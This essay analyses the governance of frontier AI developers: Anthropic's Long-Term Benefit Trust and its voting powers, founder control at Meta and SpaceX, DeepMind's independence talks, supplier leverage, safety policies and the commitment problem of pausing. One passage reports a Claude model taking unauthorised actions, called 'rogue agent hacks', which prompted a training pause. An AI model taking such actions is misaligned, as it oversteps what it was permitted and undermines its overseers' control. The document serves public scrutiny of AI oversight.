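The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its votes always make up 50.1% of the total, so their number rises with the number of Class A shares:

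Class F votes = (50.1 ÷ 49.9) × Class A votes

With 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion votes, or 50.1% of the total. If the company sells another billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 11.04 billion votes, which is still 50.1%. The new shares reduce the founders' portion of the profits but not their control.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so together they have somewhat more than 50.1%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and a founder could give away up to 98% and still have a say over the Class F share, Lichtenberg reports. A founder who had done so would lose little money by choosing caution, but also little by running the company badly, and public shareholders couldn't do anything about the bad management.

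### Three votes on a seven-seat board

Suppose the trust has filled its four seats, the founders' votes have filled the other three, and the two sides disagree.

The founders can fill any of the three general seats, because their candidate gets more than half of the votes even if every other shareholder votes against. The trustees can fill any of their own four seats, subject to the approval requirement on one of them, because the founders and the public have no vote there. The founders also can't use the Class F share to remove those directors later.

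Under Delaware law, a merger generally needs the approval of the board and then of the holders of a majority of the votes. If the founders want to sell Anthropic to a larger company and the trust's four directors refuse, the board rejects the sale by four votes to three. If one of the four changes sides, the board approves it, and the founders' majority then carries the shareholder vote. If the trust's directors want a sale and the founders don't, the board approves it and the shareholders reject it. Either side can therefore block a merger, but neither can force one through, leaving aside any separate vote that the law or the charter gives to one class. Class T has no vote on a merger, so the trustees can act only through their directors.

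With one trust seat vacant, the board would split three to three and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would decide. According to loops, the certificate of incorporation in force in October 2026 lets the chief executive break a tied board vote if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

A vote on changing the trust itself is harder to work out. In 2023, Anthropic described three ways to make a change: the trustees can agree on it with the board, they can agree on it with the other shareholders, or a large enough supermajority of shareholders can act without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Earlier reports put the thresholds at 75% and 85%.

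If those percentages applied to today's general vote, the founders, with 50.1%, would need about half of the Class A votes to reach 75% and about 70% of them to reach 85%. But the figures date from before the public offering, when Anthropic had different classes of share. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E, which covers what Popular AI calls "specified protections". So in this example, whether the founders can overrule the trust probably depends on whether enough employees join them.

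This gives staff a formal role that OpenAI's employees lacked when they revolted in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could defend the trust against the founders, or help the founders get rid of it. They have reasons to side with the founders, who run the company they work for, and they might lose money if the trust delayed a profitable model.

### Does the trust protect the mission?

The case for the trust rests on five premises:

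1. Advanced AI can do great harm to people who have no say in the company.
2. Directors pay attention to whoever can replace them.
3. Trustees with no financial stake will choose directors who take those people's interests seriously.
4. The trustees will learn of a serious problem in time to act.
5. Nobody can take away the trust's powers when it needs them.

If all five hold, Anthropic's directors have a reason to protect the public even when it costs shareholders money. Most of the dispute is about the trustees, the information they get, and how secure their powers are.

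The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a task is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' role in selecting the first trustees could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Only one of those five, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee in October 2026. This turnover weakens the founders' direct influence, though each group of trustees has picked the next. One-year terms also make it easy to drop a trustee who causes trouble.

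The rule against financial interests applies to the trustees, but Anthropic's account mentions no similar rule for the directors they elect. The account also notes that companies often pay directors in shares to align them with shareholders. If Anthropic pays its directors that way, the people who vote on the board have a financial stake that the trustees lack.

Critics also question the trustees' expertise. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The first group of trustees included Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In October 2026 the trustees were Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Bernanke; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national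 security. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the prospectus still lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees are meant to have.

Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that the trustees' job is governance. When Bernanke joined, Shah said that the institutions built around AI "will matter as much as the technology itself", and the company pointed to Bernanke's knowledge of economics. This is a good answer for choosing directors, which mostly requires judging people. It is less convincing for deciding whether those directors are handling a dangerous model well. A trustee without technical training would usually depend on Anthropic's staff to point out that a test result is alarming or that nobody ran an important test.

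The trustees get regular safety briefings and can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. But the company prepares the briefings. The two examples of advance notice in loops concern transfers of models and shares, not ordinary releases. If managers played down a problem, the trustees could be in the same position as Blue Bell's directors.

The longest-running doubt about the trust is whether its powers are secure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argued that shareholders might be able to override the trust and that outsiders couldn't check because its terms were secret. Its author had also worried about the unpublished milestones for electing more directors. After a press report gave dates on which the trust would gain its second and third seats, the author called this encouraging and stopped asking to see the milestones, but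 remained concerned about investors' power over the trust.

The terms stayed largely secret for another two years. In early October 2026, loops found no way in the certificate of incorporation for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The certificate also referred to an unpublished voting agreement. The trust seemed to be a party to it, and loops said it might restrict the trust's choice of directors. The prospectus disclosed more later that month, but by then the trust had been electing directors for more than two years.

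Anthropic defends the override on the grounds that the trust is an experiment. In 2023 it said it wasn't ready to hold the trust out "as an example to emulate", and that people rarely get a structure like this right at the first attempt. Its prospectus similarly justifies planning for the loss of the Class T share as a way to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share passed to someone with no obligation to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. The prospectus also describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

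It is reasonable to want a way to override the trust, because five people who choose their own successors and control a frontier developer could do a lot of damage if nobody could stop them. The problem is that this power rests with voting shareholders, who include the founders and employees whose work the trust's directors supervise. Amazon and Google no longer look like the main threat, since their Class N shares carry no general vote. The trust is now probably better protected against outside investors than against the company's own leaders.

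The trust still has power. To overrule it, the founders would need to persuade their own staff to vote against a body that Anthropic set up to protect the public, and they would probably have to do so in front of shareholders and the press. Until they succeeded, the trust's directors could use their majority to dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. The structure is likely to work best when employees are divided or side with the trust. It would offer much less protection if the founders and staff agreed and were both wrong.

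### How the trustees have used their powers

The trustees' main known use of their power is electing directors. They elected the technology executive Jay Kreps in 2024, and have also elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, who joined in April 2026; and apparently Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell didn't mention the trust, but loops worked out by elimination that the trustees must have elected him.

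Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trust's choices therefore affect which directors look most closely at dangerous models. All three are experienced executives or officials who could plausibly stand up to a chief executive, but none comes from AI safety research.

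The trustees have been slow to fill seats. Under the timetable quoted in 2024, they could elect three of five directors from that November, but their directors seem to have become a majority only when Narasimhan joined almost a year and a half later. Kreps resigned the next month, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In those months, the trust-elected directors could at most have tied a vote, even if they all voted together.

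The trust has also been short of members, with one of its five places vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was not among the four trustees whom Lichtenberg listed in October. High turnover matters because the trust depends on its members' judgment and on their knowing the company well, and two of the four had been there for less than five months.

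The trustees are not known to have removed a director, and their directors are not known to have outvoted Anthropic's managers. There is also no public sign that the trustees used their power to commission an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. A review would have been an easy way to get information that managers hadn't filtered, without confronting the founders. The trustees also haven't explained what they advised in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

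Supporters can reasonably answer that a body with the power to replace directors may get its way in private without ever using it. Anthropic said from the start that it expected the trust to intervene only in long-range questions and extreme events, not in ordinary commercial strategy. But the public record would look the same if the trustees had never objected to anything, and outsiders can't tell the difference because the trust doesn't have to make any public filings of its own.

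## Founders, parent companies and large investors

Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind have no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust, so whoever controls the shares also decides how much priority to give safety. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few large companies for money and computing power, and those companies can put pressure on them even without voting rights.

### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

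Founders usually keep control by holding a class of shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares and the founder owns ten of them. The founder's shares carry ten votes each, and the other 90 carry one each. The founder has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%, while owning a tenth of the company.

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). He holds more than 61% of the votes, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

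Elon Musk holds a larger majority of the votes at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, on 2 February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale at 82.3% if the banks running it bought all the extra shares on offer, and SpaceX later announced that they had. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* puts his economic stake at 48.4%.

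Meta's directors could legally dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, though he could then use his votes to replace them. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, because only holders of the ten-vote Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director, and he owns most of those shares. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), investment officials pointed out that he can therefore be fired only if he votes for it.

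SpaceX's bylaws also make it hard for other shareholders to object. Anyone suing on the company's behalf must hold 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, so almost no shareholder could bring a suit like the one over Blue Bell's ice cream. Putting a proposal to a shareholder vote generally requires a 3% stake too, and the proposer must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. That means asking Musk, because all the other shareholders together have less than 18%.

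xAI once had a formal duty to the public. As a Nevada benefit corporation, it had to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and publish a report, The Decoder explained when the company took that form. It gave up the status in May 2024, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then in a legal fight with OpenAI over its own public mission. A benefit corporation's duty lasts only as long as the shareholders want it to, and at a company with one dominant owner that means as long as the owner does.

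### Is it good that nobody can overrule the founder?

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) defends unequal votes by saying that they let the board and managers focus on the long term. This argument can also apply to safety. Shareholders who want quick returns may try to replace a chief executive who delays a profitable model for safety reasons, and a founder with most of the votes can outvote them. Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes partly to protect themselves from such pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

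But this only works if the founder wants the delay. A founder who is in a hurry, or wrong about a danger, can use the same votes to stop other shareholders from correcting the mistake. CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, argued in a letter to SpaceX that a single class of voting shares keeps a board accountable to all its shareholders. Musk, who has more than about 75% of the votes at SpaceX, has made a similar point about Tesla, his car company. In early 2024 he said that he wanted about 25% of the votes there, which would give him influence but "not so much that I can't be overturned".

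It is less clear that other shareholders would use more power to make AI safer. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, a proposal asking the board to work towards equal votes won 26.5%, according to corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*. Zuckerberg's shares carried about 3.42 billion votes. The shares that Meta (2026) counted at the meeting carried about 5.18 billion in all, so he had roughly 66% of the votes present and everyone else had 34%. If he voted against the proposal and everyone present took part, the support among other shareholders was:

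26.5 ÷ 34 ≈ 78%

By the same calculation, a proposal on overseeing Meta's use of data in AI won only about 30%, and one on data protection in AI chatbots about 19%. Both would have failed even if Zuckerberg's votes had not been counted. A similar proposal related to human rights did better in 2025, winning more than 46% of the other shareholders' votes by its sponsors' count, according to ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). Still, most of Meta's investors seem to want the power to overrule Zuckerberg more than they want him to be more careful with AI.

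### DeepMind's bid for independence

A parent company that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can replace the subsidiary's directors at any time and usually controls its budget. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, accepted this position when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million.

DeepMind's founders asked for two safeguards as part of the sale to Google: a ban on military uses of their technology and an ethics board. Hal Hodson reported in *1843* magazine in 2019 that a signed agreement gave this board control over any AGI that DeepMind created. On paper, the board had more power than Anthropic's trustees have. But Google never published its membership, and the board seems to have done very little. Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024) describes a single meeting, which Musk attended, at SpaceX's headquarters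 in 2015.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for legal independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a structure without shareholders, like that of some nonprofits. Alphabet, Google's parent, would have kept funding the laboratory and received an exclusive licence to its technology, but could not have used it for weapons or surveillance. Google ended the talks that spring.

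DeepMind had little bargaining power with Alphabet. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. DeepMind's leaders could have threatened to resign, but they had already sold the shares that would have let them insist on their terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders, by contrast, set up bodies to protect their companies' missions before raising most of their money, when investors who disliked the terms could decline to invest.

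Google also tried an outside ethics council for the whole company. On 26 March 2019 it named eight members, who were to meet four times that year and advise on issues such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Because the council could only give advice, closing it removed little restraint on Google, but the episode shows how easily a company can abolish a body that exists only as long as the company wants it.

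Managers now decide on releases. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google formed Google DeepMind in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its other main AI research group. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's safety policy, councils of the company's own staff review dangerous models. The original ban on military use no longer holds as a general rule either. In a February 2025 blog post that Hassabis co-wrote, Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

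### Influence without votes

A supplier or investor can put pressure on a developer by refusing it more money, calling in a debt or withholding computing power. It can also offer jobs to the developer's staff, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

Microsoft still has a large commercial interest in OpenAI. After the October 2025 restructuring, it owned about 27% of the business and had rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. But AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in total OpenAI computing contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle. Microsoft's share of those contracts is about a third, so OpenAI probably depends on Microsoft less than in 2023.

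Those terms are documented, but AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. The claim that Microsoft could use its contract to influence a release is therefore only an inference, and there is no public evidence that it has tried.

Anthropic's position is clearer because it had to file its main contracts before going public. Some of the companies it pays for computing are also its shareholders and lenders (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The minimum cloud payments in the table come from Sean (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*), and the funding figures come from Nolan (2026), InterCapital and Rijo (2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

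| Company | Funding for Anthropic | What Anthropic owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Up to $40 billion pledged in April 2026, of which $30 billion depends on milestones | At least $121.3 billion for cloud computing |
| Amazon | $8 billion invested earlier; up to $25 billion more pledged in April 2026, of which $20 billion depends on milestones | At least $110.0 billion for cloud computing |
| Microsoft | $5 billion pledged in late 2025 | At least $44.9 billion for cloud computing |
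| Broadcom (chipmaker) | Up to $42 billion in credit, only for renting chips | Repayment with 9% interest, or 13% on credit issued during a "Breach Period" |

Anthropic must pay for the cloud capacity as the suppliers deliver it, even if the capacity goes unused. It can leave these three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, according to AIStockWire. A company with fixed bills this large needs its revenue to keep growing, so any long delay to a model is expensive.

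Some of the funding adds to that pressure. Google can tie its $30 billion to revenue targets, Rijo reports. If Anthropic held a model back for six months after a bad safety test, it might miss a target and lose some of the money, even if no one at Google asked it to release the model. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public contracts, so outsiders can't tell how long it could delay a model without missing one. Amazon's credit, by contrast, becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so holding back a model would not by itself cut it off.

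Broadcom is a lender and a supplier to Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic's use of extra chip capacity from 2027 depends on Anthropic's continued commercial performance. On $10 billion of credit, the higher interest rate would cost Anthropic another $400 million a year. But Broadcom would also suffer if Anthropic got into financial trouble. Epoch AI estimates that investors have lent roughly $35 billion to buy chips for Anthropic, and says Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of this financing if Anthropic stops paying.

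These contracts show that Anthropic's suppliers profit from its growth and that some of their support depends on it, but not that any supplier has demanded a release. The public record is also incomplete. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business ties, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

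The most open threat has come from SpaceX, a competitor. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk later called the deal a 180-day lease with a right to cancel after that, and said SpaceX might need the capacity back, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

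Musk also wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release contained no such clause. The programmer Simon Willison presumed, in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), that Musk would decide what counted as harm. Such a clause may hardly matter if SpaceX can cancel the deal anyway, though cancelling would be costly. One unnamed customer provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in its first results as a listed company, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers that this was Anthropic.

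### Who could stop a release?

If the person in control wanted to release a model that the company's own testers considered dangerous, OpenAI's safety committee and the directors Anthropic's trust elects would have the legal power to stop the release, though either group might lack the courage or the information to do so.

Meta's directors could vote against Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them. SpaceX's directors would be even less likely to prevail, because Musk can remove most of them but they can't remove him. Google DeepMind has more people who could say no, since either Pichai or Alphabet's board could overrule Hassabis. But Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, rather than Pichai, control the votes that elect the board, so if they agreed on a release, nobody inside the company could stop it for long.

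Suppliers are unlikely to provide the missing oversight. SpaceX would have to give Anthropic 90 days' notice before ending supply, and by then millions of people could have used the model. Meta, Google and SpaceX also own large data centres, so a cloud company has much less power over them than over OpenAI or Anthropic.

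## Safety policies that companies write for themselves

A safety policy is a document in which an AI developer publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if they appear. Even a company whose founder nobody can overrule can write one, and outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

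### What a policy contains

Most policies consist of if-then rules. If a model turns out to be able to do something dangerous, the company must take certain precautions before going further.

A policy starts with a list of dangers. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of their successors. Google DeepMind's list also includes harmful manipulation and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Meta's 2025 policy covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

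For each danger, the company sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it thinks new safeguards are needed. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic training in making a known biological threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could let an expert develop a new and highly dangerous biological threat.

Evaluations then have to show whether a model has reached the threshold. Testers may ask it expert-level biology questions, or compare how well novices plan a task with and without its help. They need to draw out the model's full abilities, since a model that fails with poor instructions may succeed for a determined user. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve policies address this.

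If the model has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards. These usually include filters to block dangerous answers, and security measures to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters.

A company may not be able to build good enough safeguards in time, so its policy also needs conditions for stopping. METR found that nine policies set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies covered only release, although an unreleased model can still be stolen or misused by staff.

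Finally, all twelve companies allow for changes to their policies. This is necessary because the science of testing is young, but it also lets a company relax a rule it has trouble keeping. After its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The company explained that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, and the lapses were small.

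### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

The table compares four policies. Anthropic's dates from July 2026 and the other three from 2025.

| Developer | Who decides | Exception for what others do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Can go ahead despite high risk because competitors pose it too, if the board and the trust approve |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, on advice from staff; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Can relax safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
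| Google DeepMind | Councils of the company's own staff | May follow the policy only if other developers adopt similar rules |
| Meta | A team of senior leaders | Counts only harms that the model would "uniquely enable" |

At all four companies, the managers or staff who first decide whether a model is too dangerous work for a business that wants to release it. Each policy also has an exception that depends on what other developers do or what other tools already make possible. Each exception is reasonable on its own, but if every developer relaxes its safeguards because another one has, they could all end up with weak ones.

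Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out and interpreting the policy. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to it, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic also needs the trustees' approval whenever a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, a power that their Class T share does not give them. However, the officer's power to interpret the policy probably includes judging when a role is "major", and the board could remove the approval requirement without the trustees' consent.

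California law requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so breaking a promise in the policy would not automatically break the law.

A code of conduct for models tells them how to behave, whereas a safety policy tells the company when to hold a model back, including a model that has not learned to follow the code. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft tells models, for instance, to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027.

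### The commitment problem

A company gives up nothing when it promises to stop. By the time it has to keep the promise, it has a valuable model, large bills and competitors close behind, so it has good reasons to change its mind. Economists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose companies A and B each promised to pause if their models became dangerous, and both companies' models are now dangerous. The first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, counting both profit and safety, and the second is how good it is for B.

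| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing either way, and so does B. Both therefore continue and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if both paused.

An unconditional promise to pause does not help. If A pauses whatever happens, B gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing, so B will continue and A will get 0.

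Now suppose A promises to pause only as long as B does, and can see what B is doing. B can no longer get 4, because A would start again as soon as B continued. B has to choose between 3 (both pause) and 1 (both continue), so it pauses. A also risks little, because if B refuses from the start, A continues and gets 1, as it would have without the promise.

All this depends on A noticing in time. Let *p* be the probability that A catches B training in secret before B gains anything from it. B gets 1 if A catches it and 4 if not, so on average cheating is worth:

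1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so B will keep it if *p* is greater than 1/3. A more valuable lead calls for better inspection. If leading alone were worth 10 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 10 − 9*p*, and *p* would have to be greater than 7/9, or about 78%. Anthropic made the same point in a blog post quoted in *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), writing that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to cheat is enormous.

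The numbers in the table are only assumptions, and the 0 for pausing alone is the most doubtful. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the usual case against a one-company pause ignores many of its possible effects. For example, a pause by a leading developer might alarm governments into acting. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If such effects raised the value of pausing alone from 0 to 2, A would do better to pause even if B continued. But a company gives up much less by copying a popular practice than by losing its lead, so the effect Amodei describes is probably weaker for pauses than for most other safety measures.

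### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company made an unconditional promise to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. For a while the policy seemed to work. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them.

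On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that had no unconditional promise to pause. The timing is consistent with the commitment problem, but it doesn't show that the approaching threshold was the motive, since reaching it would first have required Anthropic to make a written case about the model's risks, not to pause automatically.

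Anthropic's explanation is similar to the two-company example. It argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers, and that if one careful developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

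The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also contains two conditional promises to delay development and release:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
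- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The second promise resembles A's conditional promise, but without the inspectors. Anthropic would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. The first promise will seldom apply either, if Amodei is right that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither promise is likely to bind the company until someone builds a way to verify what developers are doing.

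In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the change to the company's policy. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replying to the post on LessWrong objected that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional. The critic called the change "massive", arguing that Anthropic could have written that its promise depended on other developers if it had meant that.

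Karnofsky reads the text correctly, but the critic is right about what the promise was worth, because people who joined, funded or praised Anthropic for promising to stop at a certain point were relying on a rule that its board could remove. Anthropic also changed its policy before the situation it was preparing for had occurred. The new policy describes a careful developer pausing while others race ahead as something that "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

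Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks in summer 2026, following two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This is some evidence that a company will accept a short pause when no rule requires one. But Anthropic chose when to start and set the criteria for finishing, so the episode can't show what it would do if a pause threatened its position.

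### The threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Either of two developments would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

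Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each improve threefold in a year without much help from AI. Together they would multiply models' effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026. The second change, on 8 July, specified that steady or slowing progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture self-reinforcing AI progress, and that a steady trend might stay steady. The argument is sound, but the change came one week before the assessment date in the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's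 models had already crossed the threshold by that date.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to modify or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if it crosses no threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases, but wants them to honour thresholds even when doing so seems pointless, "because that is what commitments are for". Outsiders learn little about what a company will do from reading its promises if it keeps only the ones it still agrees with.

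On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both conclusions can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns a trend. Acting on expectations has a clear advantage because test results describe research that has already happened, but outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't say which models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

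The policy did not require a pause at this point. It called for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic checks on how Claude tends to behave, and better internal attempts to defeat the company's own safeguards. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the work on defeating safeguards as completed on 6 October, nearly three months early. The policy's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting them alone. One is that a company should make a strong argument that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe.

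One requirement may have become stricter. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. Because the company met the threshold through models it had not yet built, it is unclear whether the requirement applies to any existing model. The company told investors it was still "evaluating the implications", and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current on 2 December.

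Amodei announced larger steps in his essay of 30 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Neither this report nor *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) links these steps to the threshold, which may or may not have led to them.

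Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry, while Anthropic adopted one of 14 days for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days wholly inadequate. If self-improving AI went through six generations, as he supposes, the waits would add only 84 days. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. The two figures roughly indicate how much delay the company will accept alone and how much it would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

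### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

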